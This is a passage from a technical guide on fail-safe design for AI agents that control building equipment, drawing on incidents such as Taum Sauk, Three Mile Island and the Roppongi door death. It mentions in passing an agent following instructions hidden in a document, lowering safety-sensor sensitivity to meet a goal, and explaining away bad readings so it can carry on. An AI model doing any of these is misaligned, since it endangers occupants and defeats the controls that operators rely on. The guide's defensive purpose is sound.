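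The repair could take nine steps, including removing the thermostat from the wall and charging it by cable for more than an hour, so an owner who was away could not do it. Nest told reporters that it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of customers, but The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016) found people still complaining that the procedure did not work. Google's release notes list a further update for unresponsive thermostats on 21 January, but a thermostat with a flat battery could not download it until someone recharged the battery.

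Homes lost heat because Nest had changed the software in many thermostats at once, not because its cloud service had gone down. The thermostat did have a fallback, described earlier in Veron's *New safety software for the Nest Thermostat*, that turned on the heat below a chosen "Safety Temperature" even if the owner had switched the thermostat off. But this fallback ran on the same battery as the rest of the thermostat. A cheap mechanical thermostat, wired separately to turn on the heat at about 7 °C, would have protected the pipes.

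Heating failed in two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland, in 2016 because their controllers could not cope with a flood of internet traffic. The controllers were reachable from the internet, and attackers used them to relay a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with traffic until it stops working. *Tietoturvan vuosi 2016* (2017), the annual review by the Finnish communications regulator Viestintävirasto, makes clear that the attackers were aiming at a target outside Finland and had no interest in the heating.

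OODA Loop's *Internet Attack shuts off the Heat in Finland* (2016) cites the building manager's account that the controllers restarted every few minutes and that most of the systems they ran, including heating, ventilation and hot water, failed for a time. Managers could not reach the controllers remotely, so a technician had to disconnect them from the internet on site. According to Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter*, the trouble lasted from late October to 3 November, and the regular maintenance staff had not recognized the cause. Nextgov's *Cyberattack Leaves Finnish Apartment Dwellers in the Cold* (2016) gives only 3 to 4 November, so it is uncertain how long the heat was off.

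These controllers were on site, but a flood of network traffic still made them restart repeatedly. Local equipment is not automatically independent of the network, and it must keep working when it receives bad traffic. A watchdog whose only response is to restart the controller can cause the same kind of loop. After two or three failed restarts in an hour, a controller should stop restarting, ignore the network and run the heating from its own sensor. If it can't do that, the valves should go to their chosen failure states.

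The closest of these cases to a cloud-hosted AI agent is the failure of Eight Sleep's Pod, a heated and cooled mattress system. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*, the Pod reportedly relies on a learned model in the cloud to control its temperature. When Amazon's cloud service failed at about 3 a.m. US Eastern time on 20 October 2025, users lost control of their beds. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reported that some beds stayed hot, others were stuck in a sitting position, and one woman had to unplug hers.

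According to the database entry, beds were stuck at their earlier settings, which would mean that they held the last command. Some users described overheating or erratic movement, which might have been a separate fault. These are customers' accounts, and nobody has published a technical investigation. Still, holding the last setting is a poor choice for a heater under a sleeping person, because the right temperature changes during the night and the person may not wake in time to correct it. Unplugging the bed worked because losing power left it as an unheated mattress, which was safe.

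The company began rolling out an "outage mode" the next day. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025), it lets the phone app connect directly to the bed over Bluetooth to switch it on or off, change the temperature and flatten the base. This manual override is useful, but someone has to be awake to use it. A timer in the bed that gradually moved it to a neutral temperature would also help people who were still asleep.

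Many larger buildings already have a better arrangement, in which each controller holds its own program and setpoints and the central system only supervises. The University of Virginia relies on this when it interrupts its central system for maintenance. University of Virginia Facilities Management's *Building Automation System Outages* says controllers "should still be functional" during the work, but the control centre can't monitor or operate equipment remotely, so the university asks occupants to check critical spaces themselves. This is what staff expect, and the university has not published a record of how past outages went. But planned interruptions give staff repeated chances to find controllers that fail without the central system, while people are prepared to respond.

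### When the agent runs in the cloud

Like the University of Virginia's central system, an agent in a distant data centre can improve how a building runs, but the building must be able to run without it. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend mechanisms that return an AI-controlled process to conventional automation or manual operation, with set thresholds for doing so. They don't give timeout figures, which depend on the equipment. They also advise buyers to ask whether a vendor's product can work on site without a constant internet connection. Such a product can keep working when the connection drops, but a model on a local server can still freeze, so it needs a watchdog too.

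The local controller can apply a few fixed rules to whatever the agent sends:

| What arrives | What the local controller does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Keeps the last accepted setpoint until it expires, then switches to fallback control |
| A late reply | Rejects it if the readings behind it are too old |
| A malformed reply | Rejects all of it and lets the watchdog keep counting down |
| Part of a linked set of commands | Carries out none of them |
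| The same command twice | Acts on it once |

Each command from the agent needs a serial number, the time of the readings behind it and an expiry time. Suppose the agent raises a school hall to 23 °C for a concert, with an expiry of 22:00, and the connection fails at 20:00. The hall stays warm until 22:00, then returns to its normal schedule. Without the expiry, it might stay at 23 °C all weekend. The expiry must also fit the watchdog calculation, so a command to hold a valve in one position may have to expire within a minute.

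Commands should give a final value instead of a change. Software often resends a message when it gets no answer, even though the first copy may have arrived. If "open the valve by another 10%" arrives twice, the valve opens by 20%. "Set the valve to 60%" has the same result however many times it arrives.

A language model might reply with a question, a refusal or "about 21, slightly warmer by the windows" instead of a valid command. The controller should treat all such replies as no command, and designers should not add a second model to interpret them. If the agent sends a Fahrenheit setpoint of 70 to a controller that works in Celsius, the number will pass a format check, and only a fixed limit on the setpoint will stop it.

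The agent shouldn't regain control as soon as it sends one good reply, because on an unreliable connection the equipment would keep switching between the agent and the fallback. The agent could first go back to giving advice for half an hour, reading the equipment's current state while the controller checks its replies without acting on them. If the fallback took over because the agent sent bad commands, a person should decide when the agent returns.

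The fallback must not depend on anything that could fail along with the agent. A second model from the same cloud provider will probably go down in the same outage, and a schedule stored only on the BMS server is no use when that server is down. Staff also have to keep the fallback's settings up to date, because a controller that last ran two summers ago may start with summer setpoints in January. Staff can test the fallback by disconnecting the agent on an ordinary cold working day, with a technician in the plant room, and leaving it disconnected until well after the longest timeout has passed.

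## Checking that the controller's readings match the real equipment

A fallback controller, like the agent it replaces, acts on sensor readings. If a reading is wrong, even a controller that works correctly can move a valve to the wrong position and hold it there. After a gas disaster in Massachusetts in 2018, investigators tested the two valves that had let the gas through and found that both worked as designed.

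### Two regulators on an abandoned gas main

On 13 September 2018, gas fires and explosions broke out in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, in the Merrimack Valley. They killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 structures. In *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates pipeline accidents, gave the probable cause as weak engineering management at the gas company. The company had taken an old main out of use without first moving the small pipes through which two valves sensed the pressure.

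The area's gas mains ran at about the same low pressure as people's stoves and boilers. Fourteen regulator stations supplied these mains, reducing the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to 0.5. Each station had two regulators, one after the other on the same pipe. One normally controlled the pressure, and the other was a backup in case the first let too much gas through. A regulator is a valve that adjusts itself using a sensing line, a small pipe that connects it to the main it supplies. The valve opens further when the pressure in that main falls and closes when it rises.

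The accident then happened in five steps:

1. In 2016 the gas company, Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, installed a plastic main to replace an old cast-iron one. The sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue station stayed on the cast-iron main. Gas could still flow between the two mains, so the readings were right.
2. Shortly before 4 p.m. on the day of the accident, a crew about half a mile away closed the valves on a pipe joining the two mains and cut it, to take the cast-iron main out of use.
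3. The pressure in the abandoned main began to fall, and so did the pressure in both sensing lines.
4. Both regulators opened further, as they should when a main needs gas. But the extra gas went into the plastic main, so the pressure in the sensing lines kept falling.
5. Both valves opened fully, and high-pressure gas flowed into pipes that led straight to people's appliances.

The room controller with its sensor on a cold window sill fails in the same way, because its commands can't change the reading.

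The backup regulator would have helped if the first one had jammed, but both measured the pressure in the same disused pipe, so one event disabled both. The station still met the federal rules, which require that no single incident, such as a vehicle hitting it, can disable both a regulator and its backup.

The company's monitoring centre in Ohio received the true pressure and recorded a sudden rise at 3:57 p.m., while the pressure in the sensing lines was falling. Staff there could not operate the valves remotely, and the regulators did not receive the centre's readings. At about 4:30 a technician at the station heard the rush of gas, turned the regulators down and isolated them.

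The parent company, NiSource, had warned staff in 2015 that a regulator would open further if anything cut off its sensing line, and that this could be catastrophic. But the precautions covered only digging within 25 feet of a station. An employee wrote in 2016 that the sensing lines would eventually have to move, yet the job instructions didn't mention them. The department that maintained the regulators took no part in the project's formal reviews.

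The NTSB had investigated seven earlier accidents in which high-pressure gas entered low-pressure mains, the first in 1969. Some began when workers opened or drilled into the wrong pipe, and one when a burst water main flooded a regulator. Only two involved a lost pressure signal. In Centralia, Missouri, in 1982, a backhoe tore off a sensing line. In El Paso, Texas, in 1977, workers isolated the section of main that held the sensing lines, almost exactly as in the Merrimack Valley. The seven cases are strong evidence that a single mistake can defeat this design, but weaker evidence about how often bad readings cause such accidents.

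After the accident, the area got high-pressure mains with a regulator at every customer's meter. Each regulator has its own overpressure protection, so a single failure is much less likely to affect more than one customer. Designers of other systems can also put the last safeguard as close as possible to the people or equipment it protects.

Someone should keep a list of every sensor in the building that the agent's commands depend on, showing which pipe, duct or room each one measures. Builders need to check the list before they move a wall or reroute a duct. Otherwise the sensor labelled "Room 12" may end up in the corridor, and the agent will heat room 12 according to the corridor's temperature.

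### An outdoor sensor that drifted

The sensing lines in the Merrimack Valley carried a true pressure from the wrong pipe. A sensor in the right place can also give a false reading. In ES Magazine, an engineer recalls testing a new university laboratory building on a winter day. In the morning, the outdoor temperature sensor, a $50 part, correctly read 17°F (−8 °C). Its reading then drifted up to about 65°F (18 °C).

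Three large air handlers drew in outdoor air, heated it and blew it into the laboratories. Each had a pump that kept hot water moving through its preheat coil. The control program ran these pumps only when the outdoor temperature reading was below 50°F (10°C), so the false reading switched off all three pumps. The valves on the coils opened fully, but without the pumps the coils could not heat the freezing air enough. Freezestats, which stop a fan when the air gets cold enough to freeze a coil, then shut down all three air handlers.

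The freezestats saved the coils by shutting down the air handlers, but no interlock connected the air handlers to the exhaust fans, which sped up and kept pulling air out of the building. The pressure inside fell so low that it took two people to pull open a stairwell door. Occupants evacuated, and a fire marshal found that the low pressure was drawing pentane, a flammable vapour, out of the floor drains.

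The engineer and a university staff member marked the sensor as unreliable and entered a realistic temperature by hand. They let the preheat coils warm up, reset the freezestats and restarted the fans in stages. As far as the engineer remembers, the university replaced the sensor but changed nothing else, so another faulty sensor could cause the same problem.

This is one engineer's account, with no official investigation behind it, but the engineer was there and each step follows from ordinary control logic. The freezestats worked because they did not rely on the outdoor sensor. The BMS data also showed that something was wrong, since the preheat valves had no reason to be fully open at 65°F. A simple program could have compared the two values and raised an alarm before the fans stopped.

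### The light at Three Mile Island

Even when every sensor works, a display can mislead people by showing what the controller ordered instead of what the equipment did. This happened in March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened correctly to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

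During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent it a signal to close. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. In October 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators relied on the light and did not act on other signs of a leak.

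At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps had started automatically and were rightly adding water, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the cooling system's pressure, and feared that the whole system was filling up. But a valve at the top of that tank was stuck open, so a high level there did not mean that the reactor had enough water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. According to the President's Commission, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

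Because the light indicated that the valve was closed, operators believed no water was escaping and took the high level reading to mean there was too much water. A similar event at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977 had already shown that the level could rise while water escaped. A relief valve stuck open, the level rose as the pressure fell, and operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. No serious harm followed because the reactor was running at only 9% power and a second valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. Engineers wrote warnings, but nobody passed the correct response on to other plants.

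Several instruments at Three Mile Island also went off their scales. A thermometer whose scale stops at 100 °C shows 100 whether the pipe is at 100 or 300. Software should therefore treat a reading at the end of the scale as missing and never pass it to an agent as an ordinary number.

### The revolving door at Roppongi Hills

When machinery moves near people, a sensor reading that shows nothing there can be dangerous. On 26 March 2004, a large automatic revolving door at the Roppongi Hills complex in Tokyo fatally crushed the head of a six-year-old boy. The Japan Times' *Deadly doors sensor was set at 135 cm* (2004) reported that an adjustment had left the ceiling sensor responding only to objects at least 135 cm tall. The boy was 117 cm tall. The report relied on unnamed police sources three days after the accident, so it is weaker evidence than an official finding. The Japan Times' *Deadly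 Roppongi door draws scrutiny* (2004) had already reported that the sensor system had a blind spot and that, according to the manufacturer, the door moved another 25 cm after a sensor tripped.

*A Revolving Door Accident and the Door Structure* (Hatamura, 2014) describes a private investigation that found the door had seven types of sensor, any of which could trigger four brakes. The investigators trapped a crash dummy in a door and measured a force of about 6,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 600 kg. Hatamura's 2007 slides, *人間と機械とが良好な関係を保つために*, give the door's weight as 2.7 tonnes and the speed of its edge as 78 cm a second. European designers had originally kept such doors light for safety, but that idea was lost in Japan, where appearance took priority.

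After the death, two Japanese ministries set up an expert panel. Japan had no standard of its own for revolving doors, and the panel's report, *自動回転ドアの事故防止対策について* (2004), compares foreign ones. The door's 25 cm stopping distance was close to the 24 cm that the British standard allowed for a door of this size. But the British standard also required a sensor that covered everything from 25 cm above the floor upwards and was active while the door was still 50 cm from the frame, which left room to stop. The American standard required sensors on the moving part of the door to detect anyone at least 71 cm tall.

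The panel counted 264 accidents with large automatic revolving doors in Japan, about half of them involving children. Twelve accidents with injuries had happened in the same tower in the eleven months before the boy's death, and a six-year-old girl had been seriously hurt at the complex four months before he died. Three men later pleaded guilty to professional negligence. The Japan Times reported that the judge held they could have foreseen the accident because of earlier ones.

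Hatamura concludes that sensors should supplement a machine that is already safe without them, and that frequent small accidents had distracted those responsible from asking how bad one could be. The transport ministry's guideline, issued after the accident, reflects both points. According to the ministry's summary, *自動回転ドアの事故防止対策に関するガイドラインの概要*, the guideline limits the speed of the door's edge to 65 cm a second. It also calls for padding that stops the door on contact before it can trap anyone, and for a thorough safety check whenever someone changes a safety function.

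Ordinary sliding doors still hit people. In 2018 an open door at a Japanese shop suddenly began to close on a woman in her 80s who was following another customer in, and she reported a broken thigh bone. According to *消費者安全法第23条第１項の規定に基づく事故等原因調査報告書* (2021), by Japan's consumer safety commission, the door industry's association receives about 130 accident reports a year, for more than two million doors. The association's count must miss many cases, because ambulance crews in Tokyo alone recorded 437 such accidents in five years.

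An agent should not treat "nobody detected" as proof that a space is empty. Many motion sensors react only to movement, so they can miss someone asleep or reading. They are good enough for dimming the lights, but not for starting a machine or turning off the ventilation in a room with fumes. The agent should also have no access to the sensitivity settings of safety sensors. An agent told to reduce unnecessary door stops might make the same adjustment reported at Roppongi Hills, and the door would seem to work better afterwards.

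### Confirming that a command worked

When an agent sends a command through a BMS, the software usually replies with something like "success". This reply is no better than the light at Three Mile Island. It shows that the BMS accepted the command, and other evidence has to show what the equipment did. For a fan, the evidence might look like this:

| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
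|---|---|---|
| The BMS accepted "on" | The message arrived | A switch on the fan is set to "off" |
| The motor draws current | The motor has power | The belt between motor and fan has snapped |
| Pressure rises across the fan | The blades are turning | A closed damper is blocking the duct |
| Air flows in the duct | Air is reaching this part of the building | The air may be too cold or too hot |

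The usual evidence for a valve is position feedback, a signal from a switch or sensor that shows how far the valve is open. The sensor should sit on the valve's stem where possible. If it sits on the motor and the coupling between the motor and the valve slips, the signal will show a movement that the valve never made.

The agent's log should record the requested, accepted and measured positions separately. Suppose the agent asks for a heating-coil valve to be 60% open, and the valve can take up to 90 seconds to move. After 100 seconds, a fixed program in the local controller checks that the measured position is between 55% and 65%. A few minutes later, it checks that the air leaving the coil is warmer. If the valve is in position but the air is still cold, the fault is elsewhere, perhaps a stopped pump as in the laboratory building. The agent should wait for these results before asking for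 more heat. Otherwise it may mistake a slow valve for a stuck one, open it much too far and overheat the room.

Position feedback costs money and adds one more part that can fail, so few buildings need it on every radiator. It is worth the money where a wrong position could injure someone, or where harm could occur before the room temperature changes noticeably.

### Adding a second reading that can fail separately

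A second sensor of the same type helps when the first one breaks, but the same dirt, heat or wrong setting can make both read incorrectly. A sensor based on different physics is less likely to share the fault. In a water tank, one sensor can measure the pressure at the bottom while another times an ultrasonic echo from the surface. Foam may disturb the echo, or silt may block the pressure sensor, without affecting the other reading.

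In the Merrimack Valley, the second sensor needed to be on the live main. An electronic gauge on the abandoned main would have shown the same falling pressure as the sensing lines, even though it works on a different physical principle. The displaced level gauges at the Taum Sauk reservoir are another example of why a sensor's location matters as much as its type. The two sensors should also have separate wiring and power, and a technician should not calibrate one by copying the value from the other.

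Sometimes the second reading already exists. For example, a BMS can compare its outdoor sensor with those on nearby buildings or with a public weather station. The comparison needs a tolerance because working sensors can disagree. Two thermometers that are each accurate to 0.5 °C can differ by 1 °C, and the distance between them might add another 2 °C. Raising an alarm only when the difference stays above 3 °C for ten minutes would then avoid most false alarms. The laboratory's sensor ended up about 27 °C too high, which is far above that threshold.

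### Setting plausibility limits

Fixed rules can also reject a reading that makes no physical sense. There are several kinds, and the local controller can apply all of them before a reading reaches the agent:

- Range: an outdoor temperature of 85 °C is impossible, so the sensor or its wiring has failed.
- Rate of change: the water in a large tank cannot warm by 20 °C in a minute.
- Lack of change: an outdoor reading that stays at exactly 12.4 °C for two days has probably frozen at an old value.
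- Consistency: the reading has to fit what other equipment is doing.

The laboratory's sensor would have passed the first three checks. A reading of 65°F is normal for much of the year, and the drift was slow enough to look like the day warming up. Only a consistency check that compared the reading with another thermometer or with the fully open preheat valves would have caught the error.

For a tank with straight sides, a consistency check needs just one line of arithmetic:

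expected rise in level = (flow in − flow out) × time ÷ surface area

A pump that delivers 60 cubic metres an hour adds 10 cubic metres in ten minutes. If the tank has a surface area of 20 square metres and nothing flows out, the level should rise by 0.5 metres. If the gauge shows a rise of only 0.1 metres, the gauge is wrong, the pump is delivering less than expected or the tank is leaking. The calculation doesn't show which, but in each case the agent should stop relying on the gauge and someone should check the equipment in person.

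Plausibility limits can also cause harm by rejecting a true reading because it is unusual. A fire, for example, will heat a room faster than the thermometer's rate limit allows. The operator's screen should therefore still show the rejected value with a warning, and the limits should never block a signal to a fire alarm or protection system.

### What the agent does when readings disagree

Engineers need to settle this before the agent starts work, because it will have a strong case for whichever reading lets it carry on. A workable rule has five parts:

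1. The agent stops sending commands that depend on the disputed reading. It does not average the two values. If one outdoor sensor reads −2 °C and another reads 24 °C, the average is 11 °C, and the laboratory's preheat pumps would have stayed off in freezing weather.
2. The local controller acts on the reading that points to the greater danger. That is the colder one for protecting pipes from frost, the hotter one for a boiler and the higher one for a tank that could overflow.
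3. An operator gets an alarm showing both values, where the sensors are and how long remains before harm is likely.
4. If nobody settles the question within half the time to harm, the equipment goes to its chosen failure state, or to fallback control that does not use the disputed sensor.
5. Whoever finds the faulty sensor marks it as unreliable and can enter a substitute value, which needs an expiry time just as the agent's commands do.

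The second part wastes some electricity when a sensor wrongly reads cold and the pumps run on a warm day, but that is cheap compared with a burst coil. It works less well where erring in either direction is dangerous. Stopping the laboratory's air handlers protected the coils but left the exhaust fans pulling against a sealed building. Designers have to find such conflicts in advance and decide what all the connected equipment will do together.

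The agent also needs a firm rule based on the Three Mile Island accident. If a protection system has started pumps, opened a vent or stopped a burner, the agent may not reverse or reduce that action, regardless of other readings. Trained people may sometimes have to do so, following a written procedure that lists the readings they must check first.

### Why an agent's explanation is not a check

Asking the agent whether a strange reading makes sense is an unreliable check, because a language model will nearly always produce an explanation. It could attribute the laboratory's false 65°F reading to a mild afternoon and suggest switching off the preheat pumps to save energy. It could attribute the falling pressure in the Merrimack Valley to people coming home and starting to cook. Both explanations are reasonable, and both would have supported the wrong action.

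The trouble is that the agent builds its explanation from the reading in question. A simple formula shows how much any piece of evidence should change someone's mind:

odds of a fault afterwards = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the sensor is faulty ÷ chance if it is sound)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the outdoor sensor is faulty. If the agent would produce an equally convincing explanation whether or not the sensor was faulty, that explanation leaves the chance at 1%, however well written it is. A separate outdoor thermometer might agree with a sound sensor 95% of the time but with a faulty one only 2% of the time. If the two agree, the chance of a fault drops to about 1 in 4,700. These figures are invented, but they show why a separate reading is better evidence than an explanation that would be equally convincing either way.

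People have the same weakness. The operators at Three Mile Island had an explanation that fitted the light and the water level, and it led them to cut off the cooling. An agent can produce such explanations faster and in better prose, which makes them harder for a tired operator to question.

A capable agent may still notice a bad reading, and it should be free to raise an alarm whenever it suspects a sensor. But the useful evidence is the additional reading it looks up, such as the weather forecast, which a fixed program or a person can confirm. Asking a second model to review the agent's explanation adds little if both see only the same faulty data.

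An agent may also explain away a disagreement between two readings, for example by saying that the sun is shining on one of the sensors. The operator can test this explanation by shading the sensor. If the sun is the cause, the two readings should then agree. The agent should leave the equipment alone until they do.

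## Limiting commands and adding an independent shutdown

Even with good sensors, an agent will sometimes send a wrong command. Fixed limits can block many of these commands before they reach an actuator, and a protection system can stop the process when one gets through. But both can fail. In December 2005, a fuel depot in England and a reservoir in Missouri overflowed three days apart. Each had a backup device to stop the flow, but people had unknowingly disabled it.

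### Five layers between the agent and the equipment

Suppose an agent runs the plant room of a public swimming pool. It chooses the water temperature and the chlorine level, and it can start and stop the two pumps that push water through the filters. These are plausible limits for such a pool:

| Layer | In the pool | What it stops | What still gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | Chlorine setpoint between 1 and 3 mg per litre | A misplaced decimal point or a wrong unit | A wrong value inside the range |
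| Rate of change | At most 0.5 mg per litre in an hour | A sudden jump | A slow drift the wrong way |
| Number of devices | One circulation pump at a time | One command that stops all circulation | A harmful command to a single device |
| Interlock | No dosing unless a flow switch detects moving water | Chlorine building up in a still pipe | Too much dosing while the water moves |
| Protection system | A separate sensor cuts power to the dosing pump at 5 mg per litre | An overdose, whatever caused it | A fault in its own sensor, setting or switch |

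The first three layers belong in the local controller. A line in the agent's instructions such as "never exceed 3 mg per litre" is useful but doesn't enforce the limit, because a model can misread it, lose track of it during a long task or follow an instruction hidden in a document instead.

When a command falls outside the permitted range, the controller can reject it and keep the last accepted value, or clamp it to the nearest permitted value. Rejecting is usually better. If the agent should send 1.5 mg per litre but sends 15, clamping sets the pool to 3, twice the intended level, and the mistake may go unnoticed. Rejecting the command leaves the setting unchanged and records the rejection in the log.

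A rate limit gives people time to notice a problem:

shortest warning time = distance to the harmful value ÷ fastest permitted rate

If the temperature setpoint of a teaching pool can rise by only 0.5 °C an hour, water at 30 °C will take at least twelve hours to reach 36 °C. Limits like this should apply only to changes in the dangerous direction, because an agent that detects an overdose must be able to stop the dosing pump at once.

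Commands that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination. Range and rate limits check one value at a time, so they would not have stopped the university laboratory's exhaust fans from running while its supply fans were off. Preventing that requires an interlock between the two sets of fans.

### Forty-eight doors at once

One night in June 2013, all the cell doors in a maximum-security wing of a Miami jail opened at the same time. AP's *Security breach investigated at Miami-Dade jail* reported that 48 doors were open for less than five minutes. In that time, four inmates attacked a fifth, who escaped by jumping from an upper floor. His lawyer said he broke a vertebra, according to CBS News' *Security Breach At Dade Jail Blamed On "Human Error"*. This was the second time in less than a month that the wing's group-release function had activated when it should not have.

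Group release was an ordinary option on the control panel, part of a $1.4 million security upgrade. The computer's log recorded only "operator error". According to TechWell's *Computer Glitch Blamed for Opening Prison Cell Doors* (2013), the corrections director admitted that nobody knew what triggered that message. Zetter's *Prison computer ‘glitch’ blamed for opening cell doors in maximum-security wing* raised the possibility that a staff member or someone working remotely had opened the doors on purpose. These press reports date from the weeks after the event, when the investigation was still open, and they establish what the equipment did but not who or what caused it.

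A limit on how many doors can open works even when nobody knows why the command was sent. If the door controller had refused to open more than two cells at a time, it would have released two people instead of a whole wing, whether the cause was a slip, a software fault or a conspiracy. The limit has to apply over a period as well as per command. Otherwise an agent could open the wing in a few seconds with 48 separate commands, each within the limit.

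A jail sometimes has to open every door, for example in a fire, so it needs a group release. But that release doesn't need to be on the same screen as routine commands or within reach of an agent. A key switch in a staffed room, wired directly to the locks, would keep the emergency function and remove it from everyday software. The same applies to any command that acts on everything at once, such as "all fans off" in a building with smoke control. A BMS often has several of these commands, and whoever sets up an agent's permissions should look for them first.

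### The reservoir at Taum Sauk

The Taum Sauk power plant stores energy by pumping water up to a mountaintop reservoir and letting it run back down through turbines. The original upper reservoir had no spillway, so once it was full, any more water could only go over the wall. On 14 December 2005, water overflowed and washed away the bank of loose rock under the wall, opening a gap about 720 feet wide and emptying the reservoir in about 25 minutes. The flood swept away a park superintendent's house, but nobody died.

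The US energy regulator appointed three engineers to find the cause. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, concluded that the pumps had overfilled the reservoir because the level gauges read too low and the backup probes sat too high.

The plant's owner, AmerenUE, had replaced both systems in autumn 2004 while lining the reservoir to stop leaks. Three pressure gauges now hung in plastic pipes on the sloping inner wall. A PLC averaged their readings and stopped the pumps at set levels. Bolts would have pierced the new liner, so the installers held the pipes with two steel cables fixed only at the top and bottom. Over the next year the pipes came loose and bowed sideways, which pulled the gauges upwards. A gauge closer to the surface has less water above it, so it gives a lower reading.

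The backup consisted of two probes near the top of the wall that detected water by conducting a small current through it. These were the heights that mattered on the day:

| Height in feet | What was there |
|---|---|
| 1598.0 | Top of the wall beside the backup probes |
| 1597.7 | Upper backup probe, and roughly the highest level the water reached |
| 1597.4 | Lower backup probe |
| 1597.0 | Lowest point of the wall |
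| 1596.2 and 1596.0 | The two probes as first installed |
| 1594.0 | Gauge reading at which the PLC would have stopped the last pump |
| 1593.7 | Gauge reading when an operator stopped that pump |

The wall stood on rock that had settled unevenly over four decades. The probes looked correctly placed because they were a few inches below the top of the wall beside them, but 33 sections of the wall elsewhere were lower than the upper probe.

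The backup had lost its usefulness in four steps:

1. In November 2004, AmerenUE tested the probes and found that they worked. Either one could stop the pumps.
2. On 30 November the lower probe stopped a pump while the gauges showed 1595.0 feet, a foot below the probe. The next day an engineer added a one-minute delay to prevent intermittent trips and went to raise the probes. The chronology records no check of whether the probe or the gauges had been wrong.
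3. The engineer then changed the logic so that both probes had to be wet for sixty seconds before the pumps would stop. Hendron and colleagues date this to December 2004 in their main text and to 15 February 2005 in their chronology. The engineer's explanation was consistency with a similar change to the probes at the bottom of the reservoir.
4. On 30 September 2005, staff measured the probes at seven and four inches below the top of the wall. Nobody could explain when or why they had reached that height, and the drawings showed them lower.

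The sixty-second delay by itself was a sensible way to ignore waves. With one pump running, the full reservoir rose a foot in about 15 minutes, so the water rose less than an inch during the delay. But raising the probes by almost a foot and a half used up the entire margin.

One warning came on 25 September 2005, when workers saw water pouring over the wall during the remains of Hurricane Rita. Two days later they found the water four inches below the top when the gauges read 1596 feet. They removed one gauge from the average because it read a foot higher than the others, and added 0.4 feet to the result. In early October they found the bent pipes, understood that the readings were too low and lowered the automatic stop by two feet. Someone also pointed out in an internal email that the lower probe should have detected the high water in September. The repair needed a diver, and by late November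 AmerenUE was still trying to schedule one.

The error then grew beyond the two feet. A different gauge on the pipe that carried water down to the power station gave a useful second reading whenever the water was still. At 5:50 a.m. on 13 December it showed 1595.88 feet while the reservoir gauges showed 1591.68, a difference of 4.2 feet that was unchanged at 7:20. A fixed rule that compared the two readings whenever the pumps were off could have blocked the next pumping cycle, almost a day before the breach.

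There was another warning sign in the reservoir gauge readings that night. After the second pump started, the reading stayed level for about 12 minutes, although two pumps should have raised the water by about two feet in that time. The first pump stopped automatically at 4:39 a.m. Operators had been instructed to stop the other just before the water reached the automatic limit, and one at a distant control centre did so at 5:15, when the screen showed 1593.7 feet. Water had probably been going over the wall since 5:07.

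After the breach, the probes still worked when engineers tested them in muddy water, in cold water and with ice on them. The water had never reached the upper probe. RIZZO, an engineering firm that investigated for AmerenUE, judged that the original probe heights would probably have prevented the disaster. It also found that the gauges and the backup probes ran through the same PLC, and that there was no other way to stop the pumps if that PLC failed.

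### How many sensors must agree

Changing "either probe" to "both probes" changed the voting logic, the rule for how many sensors must agree before a shutdown. Engineers call the first rule one out of two and the second two out of two. Suppose each probe independently has a 0.05 probability of failing to respond to high water.

- With one out of two, the shutdown fails only if both probes fail: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 time in 400.
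- With two out of two, it fails if either probe fails: 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, or about 1 time in 10.

Under the second rule, the same two probes are therefore 39 times as likely to miss an overflow. They are also more likely to miss one than a single probe, which would fail 1 time in 20.

The second rule has an advantage, which is why people choose it. Suppose each probe also has a 0.02 probability of giving a false signal in a given month. With one out of two, either false signal stops the pumps, so the monthly probability of a false trip is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396. With two out of two, both must be wrong together, and it falls to 0.0004. A third probe offers a compromise:

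| Rule | Shutdown fails when needed | False trip in a month |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| One out of two | 0.0025 | 0.0396 |
| Two out of two | 0.0975 | 0.0004 |
| Two out of three | 0.00725 | 0.0012 |

For one pump and one tank, one-out-of-two voting is usually the right choice, because a false trip interrupts a night's pumping while a missed trip may destroy the dam. Two-out-of-three voting is worth the extra probe where a false trip is itself dangerous or very expensive.

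All these figures assume that the probes fail independently. At Taum Sauk they didn't, because both were too high for the same reason. A common way to allow for this is to estimate the share of failures that would disable both probes at once. If that share is 10%, the calculation for one out of two becomes:

0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)² ≈ 0.007

That is nearly three times the earlier figure. Most of it comes from the shared failures, so a third or fourth probe would hardly reduce it. The two gas regulators in the Merrimack Valley had the same weakness because both sensed the pressure in the same abandoned main.

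The voting rule barely matters once both probes are above the lowest point of the wall, because the water overflows before it reaches either one. On 14 December 2005, the water reached the lowest point at about 5:07. It may later have passed the lower probe, but at a foot every 15 minutes it would not have done so until about 5:13. The operator stopped the last pump at 5:15, so the old, safer rule would have stopped it at most two minutes earlier, after the overflow had begun.

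### The missing padlock at Buncefield

Three days earlier, a petrol tank had overflowed at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, north of London. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the Control of Major Accident Hazards Competent Authority, which regulates such sites. The tank began filling on the evening of 10 December. At 3:05 a.m. its gauge stuck, and the displayed level stayed flat while the petrol kept rising. All three of the tank's level alarms used the reading from the stuck gauge, so none sounded.

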